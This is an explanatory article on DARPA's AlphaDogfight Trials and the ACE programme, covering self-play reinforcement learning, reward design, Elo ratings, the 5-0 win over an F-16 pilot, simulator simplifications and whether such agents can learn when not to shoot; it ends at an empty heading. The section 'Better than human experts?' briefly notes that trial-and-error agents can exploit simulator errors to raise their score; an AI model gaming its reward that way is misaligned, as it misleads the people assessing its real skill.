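# Air combat skill learned by self-play: the AlphaDogfight Trials, Air Combat Evolution and the problem of restraint

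## Dogfights, reinforcement learning and the two DARPA programmes

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a competition in 2019 and 2020 between computer programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another at close range. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, ran them as a prelude to a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which later put similar programs in control of a real F-16. The strongest entrants had learned to fight by trial and error in simulation, and in August 2020 the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0. But pilots also have to know when not to shoot, and it is unclear whether the same training could teach this.

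### What happens in a dogfight

A dogfight, also called within-visual-range combat, is a close-range air fight in which each pilot can see the other aircraft. A one-on-one fight typically opens with the two aircraft flying towards each other, and their first pass is called the merge. Each pilot then turns hard to get behind the other, because a fighter's gun points forwards and a pilot cannot shoot back at an enemy behind them.

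Pilots in a dogfight try to reach the control zone, a region behind the opponent. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that an attacker there can counter any defensive move and still keep the controlling position. An attacker who arrives too fast slides past the defender, which pilots call an overshoot, and the two may swap roles. Practice fights also have a "hard deck", a minimum altitude that stands in for the ground. In the trials' simulator, built by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where DeMay and colleagues work, the hard deck was at 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that sank below it lost.

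The simulator counted damage without simulating bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who built Lockheed Martin's entry, write in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from the attacker's nose. They call this cone the weapons engagement zone.

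New fighter pilots learn the standard turns and positions for a dogfight, called basic fighter manoeuvres, soon after they can take off, navigate and land. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), which announced ACE, says that dogfights "should be rare in the future", but that pilots still learn them because dogfighting tests a pilot's performance and lets others learn to trust it. Pope and colleagues add that a pilot has to master these manoeuvres before moving on to harder missions, such as escorting other aircraft or suppressing air defences. DARPA (2020) said that a human pilot needs nearly a decade to reach the level of the final contest.

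Dogfighting also suits programs that learn by trial and error, which need a measurable outcome above all. The 2019 notice points out that a dogfight has a measurable outcome and a clear objective, and that the physics of the aircraft limit what can happen in it.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In a simple example, two aircraft fly straight, one 2,500 feet behind the other with its nose on the target. The program flying the rear aircraft is the agent. It observes the distance between them, which is the state, and has two possible actions, to hold its speed or to speed up. Each second it receives a reward equal to the damage it does. Pope and colleagues give the simulator's damage per second as (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, where *d* is the distance in feet, so 2,500 feet earns 0.2 and 2,000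 feet earns 0.4.

The return is the total reward over a stretch of the fight. If the agent holds its speed for three seconds, its return is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. If it speeds up enough to gain 250 feet every second, its return is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9. The agent knows none of this at the start, so it tries both actions many times and shifts towards whichever has led to higher returns. Its policy is the rule it ends up with for choosing an action in each state.

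In the toy case, the simulator counts no damage inside 500 feet, so if an agent keeps closing, its reward rises every second for about eight seconds and then drops to zero. A good policy eases off before that. Training can find such a policy because it improves the return rather than the next second's reward, though designers usually count distant rewards for somewhat less than near ones. The agent has to keep experimenting, because if it only repeats what has worked so far, it will never discover that easing off gives a higher return.

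The real task was much larger. The agent received the positions, speeds and attitudes of both aircraft and set four controls (aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle) 50 times a second. A fight could last 300 seconds, or up to 15,000 decisions. An agent that moves the controls more or less at random will hardly ever keep a turning jet inside a two-degree cone, so Pope and colleagues warn that it may never receive a reward and never learn anything.

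When an agent scores too rarely to learn from the score alone, designers usually turn to reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, for instance for getting closer to the opponent. Because the designers choose these rewards, their own idea of good flying can influence the training.

The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against current and earlier versions of itself, or against a pool of such agents. Its opponents improve as it does, which keeps the fights close enough to learn from.

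### Programs built from what pilots know

Researchers have worked on automated air combat since the 1950s, and one long-standing approach was to learn from pilots how they fight and write that down as rules. Elicited expertise is knowledge that engineers get from skilled people in this way, by interview, observation or review, and build into a system. A group at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began TacAir-Soar in 1992 to fill military simulations with aircraft that behaved as if people were flying them. The program shows how much elicited expertise software could incorporate.

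Jones, Tambe and colleagues (1993) describe the start of the work in *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators*. They took a simple training scenario, the interception of an aircraft that holds a steady course and does not fight back. They analysed the tactics and interviewed former pilots and radar intercept officers to learn both the tactics and the reasons for them. For example, pilots approach well to one side of the target's path because they may miss with their long-range and medium-range missiles and then need room to turn in behind the target for a short-range shot. A programmer could have written a rule telling the agent to approach this way, but an agent that also has the reason can find its way back into position when something goes wrong. The 1993 version reasoned about 13 to 17 types of goal, depending on the simulator.

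TacAir-Soar grew quickly, and by 1997 it had more than 4,500 rules, which carried out over 400 distinct operations (Jones and Laird, 1997, *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*). The rules came mainly from military experts and documents. In an exercise that year, the system flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999, *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*).

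The developers could also trace behaviour to its source. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, reports that hyperlinks connected the rules to the doctrine and expert interviews behind them, and that experts then judged how the simulated aircraft behaved. The rules covered procedure as well as tactics. In a 1998 demonstration, a human flight leader ordered a TacAir-Soar wingman onto a new heading. The wingman kept its course and asked for authentication, because the procedures in force required pilots to verify unknown directives.

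Programs built on rules of this kind could also fight. In a week-long simulator exercise in July 1998, TacAir-Soar flew over 200 sorties, and on the first two days it scored more air-to-air kills than the pilots in training. Nielsen and colleagues were not entirely pleased, because its aircraft were so busy chasing enemy fighters that they neglected their bombing missions. The missions also involved many aircraft and missiles, and the trainees had caught up by the third day, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would do in a gun duel with an expert. Still, TacAir-Soar outscored human pilots in a simulator without reinforcement learning, after years of interviews and rule-writing. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, by contrast, DeMay and colleagues saw the leading teams' agents fly something resembling basic fighter maneuvers after four months.

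### From the simulator to the aircraft

DARPA set up ACE mainly to "increase warfighter trust in autonomous combat technology", as its 2019 notice put it, rather than to win dogfights. In its formal call for proposals, quoted in Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen*, DARPA promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust". Calibrating trust means matching a pilot's reliance on a system to the system's actual reliability. DARPA imagined a pilot who leaves the split-second flying to programs and commands a group of uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. The AlphaDogfight Trials were a separate and smaller first step, confined to one-on-one fights. The programme manager, Dan Javorsek, said afterwards that their goal was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot" (DARPA, 2020).

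The main dates are these:

- May 2019: DARPA announced ACE.
- October 2019: DARPA chose eight teams for the trials, among them a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin.
- November 2019 to August 2020: The teams met in three trials and one extra online round. The agent of a company called Heron Systems won the final and then beat the human pilot.
- December 2022: ACE developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School had modified for experiments, and the agents controlled it in the air, as DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) relates.
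- 2023: The X-62A, under an agent's control, flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE*, a summary of the programme, calls these the first such tests in the air and says that they continued in 2024.
- May 2024: The Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in an AI-controlled F-16 while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour, as Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported.
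- April 2026: Agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, which the Air Force made public in August, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).
- July 2026: DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit that ACE had developed. A switch in the cockpit returns control to the pilot.

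Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights are now routine for AI-enabled systems and that the next step is combat beyond visual range. DARPA has a successor programme for this, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). At such distances the pilot cannot see the other aircraft before deciding whether to shoot, so the decision depends on sensor data and someone's interpretation of it.

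### Tactical skill and restraint judgement

Tactical skill is the ability to manoeuvre and aim well enough to defeat an opponent someone has already chosen as a target. One example is the overshoot, in which a pilot with an enemy closing in from behind cuts speed sharply so that the enemy flies past and ends up in front. DeMay and colleagues programmed this manoeuvre as a rule into one of their simpler practice opponents.

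Restraint judgement is the ability to tell when force that is possible should not be used. For example, a pilot intercepts an unidentified aircraft that is heading for a city and not answering the radio. The pilot gets behind it, well within range, and sees an airline's markings and cabin windows. The radio has most likely failed, so the pilot holds fire, although the shot would be easy. Getting into position behind the airliner took tactical skill, much as the intercepts of April 2026 did. Holding fire required a different ability, judging what the aircraft was and what its crew were trying to do. A hard deck also stops an agent from doing things it could do, but applying one requires only an altimeter.

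The AlphaDogfight agents never faced that choice, so their record provides no evidence for or against their restraint. Their four controls did not include a trigger, since the simulator counted damage automatically whenever the geometry was right, and the only other aircraft was always an enemy.

How much of the agents' skill came from people is harder to settle. DeMay and colleagues say that their laboratory's most advanced agents trained "via self-play without human input", but Pope and colleagues, whose agent came second in the trials, describe building expert knowledge into its rewards. The disagreement also matters for restraint. If practice alone produced the skill, practice in the right kind of simulated world might produce restraint too. If pilots' knowledge contributed, somebody would have to find out what pilots know about holding fire and put it into a form an agent can learn from.

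## The AlphaDogfight Trials: the contest, the scores and their limits

Heron Systems' agent beat the other seven teams' agents and then won all five fights against a human pilot, who never hit it. People who disagree about where the agents' skill came from agree on these scores. The simulated fights were much simpler than real ones, and most of the simplifications helped the agent, though a few helped the pilot.

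### The contest

DARPA chose eight teams of very different sizes and methods: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. One team had only four people, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). DeMay and colleagues reproduce a DARPA chart that sorts the approaches into pure machine learning, expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules, like TacAir-Soar) and hybrids of the two. There was no prize money. The winner got Javorsek's old flight helmet with its company's logo on it, as Pressman reported in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (2020).

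In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought opponents of increasing difficulty built by the Applied Physics Laboratory. Zombie flew straight and level like a cruise missile, and Rosie changed height and speed a little at set times. Bud, which was meant to stand in for a novice pilot, recognised the state of the fight and responded from a script. AlphaMav, which was meant to stand in for an expert, had learned by self-play. In November the teams' agents struggled even to fly, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. The War Zone's *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020) says that the first trial used simulated F-15s and the second introduced the F-16.

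DARPA had planned to hold the final in Las Vegas in April 2020, but the pandemic delayed it until August and moved it online. The organisers used the delay to add a round on 18 May, in which the teams' agents fought one another.

The final ran from 18 to 20 August. On the first day, the agents fought the laboratory's opponents again. On the second, every team fought every other team in matches of 20 fights, with starting positions that ranged from very good to very bad. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that the first day counted for 20% and the second for 80%. The top four teams advanced to knockout matches on the third day, in which neither side started any fight with an advantage.

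### How the simulator scored a fight

The fights took place in JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves. Both sides flew the same model of the F-16. Each aircraft lost health while it was inside the other's weapons engagement zone. A side won when its opponent ran out of health or dropped below the hard deck, and a fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

The damage formula, (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500 per second at a distance of *d* feet, strongly favoured close shots. A second of good aim did 0.8 damage at 1,000 feet, four times the 0.2 it did at 2,500 feet. If an undamaged aircraft has a health of 1, destroying it would take 1.25 seconds of steady aim from 1,000 feet and five seconds from 2,500 feet.

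Press accounts describe the cone in which damage counted as one degree wide, while Pope and colleagues give it an aperture of two degrees. These are most likely the same cone. An aperture is the full angle from edge to edge, so a target inside a two-degree cone is at most one degree off the line of the attacker's nose. The reward Pope and colleagues gave their own agent for a good shot also switches on at one degree. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Ben Bell, who led the work on Heron's agent, talked about a rival's nose being "off by that one degree". At 1,000 feet the cone is about 35 feet across, slightly more than an F-16's wingspan.

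The formula makes a head-on pass very valuable to an agent that can hold its aim. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other, each at 500 miles an hour. They close at about 1,470 feet per second, so they go from 3,000 feet apart to 500 in 1.7 seconds. Perfect aim throughout would do about 0.85 damage, almost enough to destroy an undamaged aircraft. An agent that turned away at 800 feet would do only about 0.66. More than a fifth of the available damage therefore comes in the last 300 feet, where a collision is also most likely.

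### The matches between agents

Heron's agent, called Falco, led on each of the first two days. Lockheed Martin's agent came sixth on the first day, against the laboratory's opponents, and second on the second day, against the other teams. It placed second overall because the second day counted for more. Perspecta's agent, which tried running away from AlphaMav on the first day and from its rivals on the second, finished last.

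| Match | Fights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin v PhysicsAI | 20 | 13–2 |
| Semi-final: Heron Systems v Aurora Flight Sciences | 20 | 17–2 |
| Final: Heron Systems v Lockheed Martin | 20 | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems v "Banger" | 5 | 5–0 |
| Lockheed Martin v an unnamed Weapons School graduate | 5 | 5–0 |

The semi-final scores do not add up to 20 because DeMay and colleagues count only kills. The remaining fights were probably draws, or possibly crashes. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, reported that one of the four finalists crashed three times that day. It also reported that Heron had 213 kills and 16 deaths in total against other agents.

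Playing 20 fights was sensible because a tiny difference could decide a single fight between two good agents. Pope and colleagues noticed that their networks' outputs differed by about one part in a million between types of graphics chip. These differences entered the simulation 50 times a second and added up, sometimes turning a win into a loss. The team rounded its agent's inputs and outputs so that it would fly the same way on any machine.

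The final was closer than the 16–4 score makes it look, at least by the losing team's account. Pope and colleagues write that Lockheed's agent did not survive the first head-on exchange in most fights, but that Heron's usually finished with only a little health left. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet it seemed to stop attacking and prepare for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept its nose on the target and continued to do damage. When Lockheed's agent survived the first exchange, it could generally gain the better position and keep it.

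If that is right, the winner of the final may have been the better shot but not the better dogfighter. A different damage formula, such as one with a heavy penalty for near-collisions, might have produced a different champion. Pope and colleagues similarly suggest that their agent would be the more trustworthy wingman where survival matters most. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their explanation fits the formula.

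### Five fights against Banger

The human pilot appeared only under the call sign Banger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes him as an operational pilot in the District of Columbia Air National Guard with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He had recently graduated from the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course at the Air Force Weapons School, which is roughly equivalent to the Navy's Top Gun. He was a strong opponent and had watched Heron's earlier matches, but he was only one pilot. He flew from a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset.

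The first four fights started at different altitudes, with neither side at an advantage, and went much the same way. The two aircraft flew at each other, Falco hit Banger during the first passes, and Banger soon ran out of health. When Banger tried to dodge an oncoming attack, Falco twisted round behind him more easily than a human pilot could. Banger had begun with the tactics pilots normally learn, and in each fight he changed something and lasted a little longer. After the fourth, he told viewers, "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life," as quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020).

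In the fifth fight Banger therefore tried to avoid trading shots at the start. He turned away hard to put distance between the aircraft, pulling up to 9 g, or nine times the normal force of gravity, and then descended towards the hard deck. For a few seconds Falco could not get its nose low enough to aim. The two aircraft then circled at 9 g near the hard deck until Falco got behind Banger and won.

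Going low was a reasonable plan. Bell told Aviation Week that in earlier trials Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations. The company had spent the months before the final fixing this, so Banger's plan targeted a fault in an older version of Falco.

Pressman says Falco won all five rounds in under two minutes, while Aviation Week reports that the match was over in ten. The shorter figure may leave out the breaks between fights.

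Five fights are also a small sample. An agent evenly matched with the pilot would win all five about once in 32 tries. The shots are more convincing than the wins because they are hard to attribute to luck. A Navy squadron commander who flies the F/A-18 reviewed the fights for The War Zone and counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by the pilot.

Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a human pilot 5–0, although news reports of the final hardly mention it. Pope and colleagues write that the top four teams had the chance to fight a Weapons Instructor Course graduate in a best-of-five match, and that their agent won by shooting from head on and from the side and by exploiting his mistakes. The pilot was probably Banger, since the description matches and the paper refers to "the human USAF pilot" as though all the finalists faced the same person. But it never gives a call sign, and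 in one place it mentions "human pilots" in the plural. There is little reason to doubt the score, since Javorsek, who ran the trials for DARPA, co-wrote the paper. If the pilot was the same, two differently designed agents beat one expert ten times in a row. That makes it less likely that Heron had merely found a single trick, but it doesn't show how other pilots would do.

### What the agents did not have to do

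Above all, the simulator gave Falco and the other agents the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and rate of turn at every step, with no sensor error. Human pilots have to work these out by looking. Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor who used to fly the F-16, told Sandboxx News that perceiving what the adversary is doing is the most difficult part of a dogfight. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the other aircraft's lift, because these reveal its next move.

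The organisers tried to give Banger the same information as the agents. His headset showed him an enlarged outline of the enemy aircraft, its distance, its relative height and how fast the gap was closing. An icon pointed towards the enemy when it was out of view, and the display flashed red when he was taking damage. But he still had to find the right number on a crowded display and act on it in the middle of a turn, so, as Overt Defense says, the headset only partly reproduced what the agents had.

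The agent, Falco, also reacted faster than a person can notice a change and respond to it. By Bell's account it changed its controls about ten times a second, and the simulator accepted new commands only every 20 milliseconds, so Air & Space Forces Magazine exaggerated when it wrote of adjustments on a "nanosecond level". Falco's aircraft had no extra performance, however, and could not pull more g than a real F-16.

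The agents also did not have to decide when to fire, because damage was automatic. Bell told Aviation Week that this spared the teams from training a decision for which the data are "really sparse". A long fight has only a few moments when pulling the trigger makes sense, so an agent would get few chances to learn from them. The Navy commander lists judging how well the weapon is tracking, and then whether to shoot at all, among a pilot's basic tasks in a dogfight. He also points out that the contest had no rules of engagement, the orders that tell military personnel when they may use force.

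Shooting was also easier than with a real gun. Bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing target, by an amount that depends on its distance and speed. In the simulator, pointing the nose at the target was enough, and Pressman compares the weapon to a laser beam. The commander reckons that a real gun would be usable for about three seconds in an ordinary head-on pass, and calls it a low-probability shot for a pilot. An agent might well learn to aim ahead too, but these fights did not test that. They also left out missiles, which might decide a real fight before anyone used a gun.

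Some of the artificial conditions helped Banger. He felt no g-forces, whereas a pilot at 9 g in a real aircraft has to tense the legs and abdomen and control every breath to avoid blacking out. The commander once kept this up for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and napped. In a real aircraft, Banger might not have been able to hold the long turn that made his last fight his best, while an agent would not have tired. But Bell thought the headset put Banger at a disadvantage overall, because it is a poor substitute for looking around a real sky.

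Banger could also learn between fights, while the organisers did not allow Falco or the other agents to train during the event. Five short fights gave him little time to use this advantage. He improved steadily, so a pilot with fifty attempts, or several pilots comparing notes, might have found a way to beat an opponent that never changed. DARPA planned to move the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada so that other pilots could try.

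Banger's training was another handicap. Safety rules in practice dogfights forbid very close passes and head-on gun attacks, and he said that habits formed under those rules made him reluctant to use these moves, which Falco used constantly.

### Better than human experts?

DeMay and colleagues write that the trials showed agents "could surpass the performance of human experts", though the comparison rests on one pilot, or two at most. They add later in the article that the agents won "with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Pope and colleagues also place their agent above human experts, and they list imperfect information among the features they still want to add to the simulation.

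There is much better support for the narrower claim that an agent with perfect information can point a simulated F-16 more accurately than an expert pilot can. The final's commentators, DeMay and Justin Mock, called this "superhuman aiming ability". Banger accepted it, telling Aviation Week that it would show "a lack of integrity" to walk away saying he did not trust the agent's fine control of the aircraft. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* quotes Mock, a fighter pilot, on the limits of the result: "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works".

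DARPA officials disagreed about how far the result applied. David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, opened the final by saying that the tools were now ready for weapons designers to use. Javorsek was far more cautious. He thought even a perfect system would take about ten years to get into a combat jet such as the F-16. He also warned that Falco might have won by "latching onto some weird digital artifact" in the simulator that nobody had thought of, and said that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed." An agent that trains by trial and error will use anything that raises its score, including errors in the simulator's physics, and such exploits are hard to tell from real skill when the agent is tested only in that simulator.

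Only real flights could settle that doubt. The X-62A flew its first dogfight under an agent's control in September 2023, and by May 2024 some of the agents tested on it were beating human pilots (Fortune, 2024). Their developers had fed data from real flights back into the simulator, which nobody had done for Falco. The later wins therefore cannot show that Falco would have coped in the air, but they make it less likely that agents trained in this way can win only by exploiting a simulator's mistakes.

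## The view that combat skill needs no human teacher

In Host's *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, Brett Darcey, a vice president of Heron Systems, credits the company's victory to reinforcement learning that covered everything from moving the controls to choosing tactics. He says some rivals used expert systems or hybrids. On this view, an agent with a simulator, a score and good enough opponents can learn to dogfight without anyone asking pilots how they do it.

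Part of the case is that pilots cannot put all of their skill into words. TacAir-Soar contained only what pilots and manuals could express. A pilot can explain why it is wise to approach a target from one side, but probably not which small stick movements keep the nose within one degree of a turning jet. The tactics pilots know are also ones that work for humans, and a program with faster reactions and steadier aim may do better with different ones.

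### Why dogfights suit self-play

Self-play needs a contest that a computer can run and score on its own, as the trials' simulator could. DeMay and colleagues add that the simulator ran much faster than real time and that its fixed rules were easy to turn into rewards. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office behind the trials, told Aviation Week that dogfighting is "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well".

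A dogfight is also close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. As the agent gets better at attacking, defending therefore gets harder for the copy it trains against, so nobody has to design harder opponents.

Another property of zero-sum games helps to explain how an agent could beat a pilot after practising only against programs. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side has a strategy that guarantees it a certain average result whatever the opponent does. If the game is symmetrical, as when two identical F-16s start on equal terms, that result is at least an even score. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to choose at random, giving each option an equal chance. An agent that came close to such a strategy in the dogfight would do at least about as well as a pilot it had never met, and better whenever the pilot made mistakes it could exploit.

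Self-play gives no such guarantee when the players need to cooperate. Two copies of a driving program might learn to keep left when they meet, which works between them but would be dangerous in a country where people keep right. A real dogfight also requires a little cooperation, because the two aircraft can collide and both lose.

### The Coliseum

DeMay and colleagues trained their agents in a framework called the Coliseum. Their laboratory had started work on it in 2018, before the trials, as a general tool for training agents to play games against each other. It works like this:

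1. The newest agent fights older versions of itself, which the Coliseum keeps in a store and no longer changes.
2. Every so often, the Coliseum works out what share of these fights the new agent is winning.
3. When the share reaches a target, the Coliseum copies the agent into the store, and training continues under a new version number.
4. The Coliseum estimates the skill of each stored agent and picks the stronger ones as opponents more often.
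5. Each time the agent reaches the target, the task also moves one step closer to the full dogfight.

Suppose the target is a 70% win rate. Version 6 wins 60% of its fights against versions 1 to 5, so it keeps training. When it reaches 70%, a copy goes into the store, and version 7 then has to reach 70% against versions 1 to 6. Because the Coliseum favours strong opponents, version 7 will meet version 6 often and version 1 only occasionally. Those occasional fights penalise an agent that has forgotten how to beat an older style of flying.

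Making the task gradually harder is called curriculum learning. An early exercise might put the opponent directly ahead, so that even a clumsy agent sometimes scores, and later exercises might place the opponent further to the side. DeMay and colleagues write that a well-designed curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary. They see that as an advantage, because a shaped reward fixes part of the solution in advance and can keep the agent from finding a better one.

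The best agent to come out of the Coliseum was AlphaMav0, the AlphaMav of the trials. DeMay and colleagues say that it trained "without human input". They presumably mean that it did not copy pilots or follow their rules, since people had certainly written the simulator and would have had to design the curriculum. This is still a strong claim, because AlphaMav0 learned its tactics from practice rather than from interviews.

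### Measuring skill with Elo ratings

To pick opponents by skill, the Coliseum needs a measure of skill, and it uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo invented to rank chess players. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the chance that one will beat the other. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, where *R* is a player's rating:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

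Heron's agent beat Lockheed Martin's 16–4 in the final, a win rate of 0.8. Under the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(16/4), or about 241 points.

Ratings change after every game, and a surprising result moves them more. In a common version of the system, the winner gains 32 points multiplied by the chance it had of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount. A favourite that is 241 points ahead therefore gains 6.4 points for a win and drops 25.6 for a loss. If it wins 16 of 20 fights, its gains and losses cancel out at about 102 points each, so the ratings have settled at a gap that matches the results.

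DeMay and colleagues warn that an accurate rating takes many games, and the two finalists played only 20. A 16–4 score is compatible with a true win rate of about 58% to 92%, so the real gap between them could be anywhere from 60 to 420 rating points. Heron's 5–0 win over Banger can't be converted into a gap, because no finite gap corresponds to a 100% win rate.

Elo ratings also treat skill as a single quantity, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Lockheed Martin's agent came sixth against the laboratory's opponents but second against the other teams, which hints that dogfighting may not fit this pattern.

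### Going round in circles

Self-play can fail if skill is not a single quantity. Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors trains only against its latest version, which always plays rock. The next version learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Each new version beats the one before it, but the fourth is exactly as good as the first. Elo ratings would not reveal the problem, since the rock, paper and scissors players would all end up with the same rating.

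Training against a store of past versions, which researchers call fictitious self-play, stops the agent from cycling through strategies. If the opponent is equally likely to play rock, paper or scissors, always playing paper wins no more often than it loses, and the agent gains nothing by switching to another option. Prioritised fictitious self-play selects the more useful opponents more often, much as in the Coliseum. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent that draws its past opponents evenly wastes time on some that are too weak or too strong to teach it anything.

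*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on small drones. A pursuer had to stay close to an evader and keep it inside a cone of vision, while the evader tried to slip out. With plain self-play, the drones at first kept countering each other's tactics. Then, in every training run, the evader's performance collapsed, and the pursuer eventually kept it in view more than 90% of the time. This was a failure to learn rather than a cycle, but the cause was related, since each drone learned against only one opponent, which kept changing.

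Training against pools of past opponents helped a great deal. Against a scripted pursuer, the evader's best score was 0.50 after plain self-play, 0.82 with fictitious self-play and 0.88 with the prioritised version. Tang and colleagues label this score as time spent in the pursuer's view in their table but treat it as survival in their text, so the figures are only a rough guide. They also report that agents that concentrated on hard opponents became slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted ones.

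Heron trained its agent against a pool of opponents, but a pool may not always be necessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to reach top-level play at an online strategy game with the agent's current version as its only opponent and a reward only at the end of each game. If that also works in dogfighting, the case for doing without human teachers becomes stronger, because people would have even less to design.

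### Heron's league

Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents. Bell told Aviation Week that the agents had different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Such a league provides more varied opponents than an agent's own past versions, which tend to share its habits. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar mixture for drone racing. Its agent raced its own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise raced opponents drawn from 20 fixed agents, some of which had trained to fly fast laps and paid no attention to rivals.

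In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Darcey compares Heron's league to the one behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's league contained main agents, which were meant to become good all-round players, and "exploiters", which were trained to find weaknesses in the others, so a main agent with a bad habit soon met an opponent that exploited it. But AlphaStar first learned by imitating records of human games. Heron seems to have skipped that step, since Bell told Aviation Today (2020) that "we were only using reinforcement learning".

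The engineers first used an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which reuses a large store of old experience, but their agents stopped improving. In February or March 2020 they switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from recent fights and limits how far each update can change the policy, and largely restarted training. In their 2025 work on simulated dogfights, Selmonaj and colleagues also got their worst results from soft actor-critic. They suggest that its stored experience may come from fights against opponents that no longer exist, which would be a particular problem in self-play.

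Falco changed its controls only about 10 times a second, so a full 300-second fight took 3,000 decisions instead of 15,000. Bell thought the slower rate made the flying smoother. It also meant the agent had to commit to a path that would keep the opponent inside the cone for the next few seconds, rather than constantly correcting its aim.

Falco's training was "model-free", meaning that the agent learned which actions worked without learning a separate model of how the fight would unfold. It did not try to predict what its opponent would do. Bell argued that a bad model would have made the agent worse, and doing without one let Heron start training on the first day.

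Host reports that Heron replayed Falco's flights and held debriefs with a subcontractor to find faults in the agent's performance. This is a little like an instructor reviewing a student's flight, but Falco did not receive the comments, and the debriefs could affect it only if an engineer changed something about the training.

### Four billion decisions

*AI Versus Ace*, a short news item on the final, says that Falco had flown 4 billion dogfights, the equivalent of about 12 years of combat experience. The two figures cannot both be right, because 12 years is about 380 million seconds, which would leave less than a tenth of a second per dogfight.

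The numbers fit if the 4 billion were decisions. At 10 decisions a second, 4 billion decisions take 400 million seconds, or 12.7 years. Darcey told Overt Defense that he thought the "four billion steps" were blocks of a hundred milliseconds, which is consistent with that rate. Since a fight could last no more than 300 seconds, 12.7 years is at least 1.3 million fights. If the average fight lasted a minute, it is nearly 7 million. Falco therefore probably fought millions of dogfights.

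Darcey also said that the agent Heron submitted had 31 years of flight time, while Aviation Week gives 30. At 10 decisions a second, 31 years would be about 9.8 billion decisions. Aviation Week gives the 4 billion as a minimum, so that figure may come from an earlier count or cover only part of the training.

Either way, Falco had far more practice than any pilot could get. Even 12.7 years of continuous flying is about 111,000 hours, some 55 times Banger's 2,000 hours in the F-16. Heron's computers had to simulate flight about 130 times faster than real time to fit this into five weeks, presumably by running many fights at once. Falco also seems to have learned very slowly from each fight. Banger adjusted his tactics after each of five fights, while an agent that learns by trial and error may need thousands to make a similar change. Self-play makes up for this because a computer can easily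 simulate that many fights.

### The head-on gun attack

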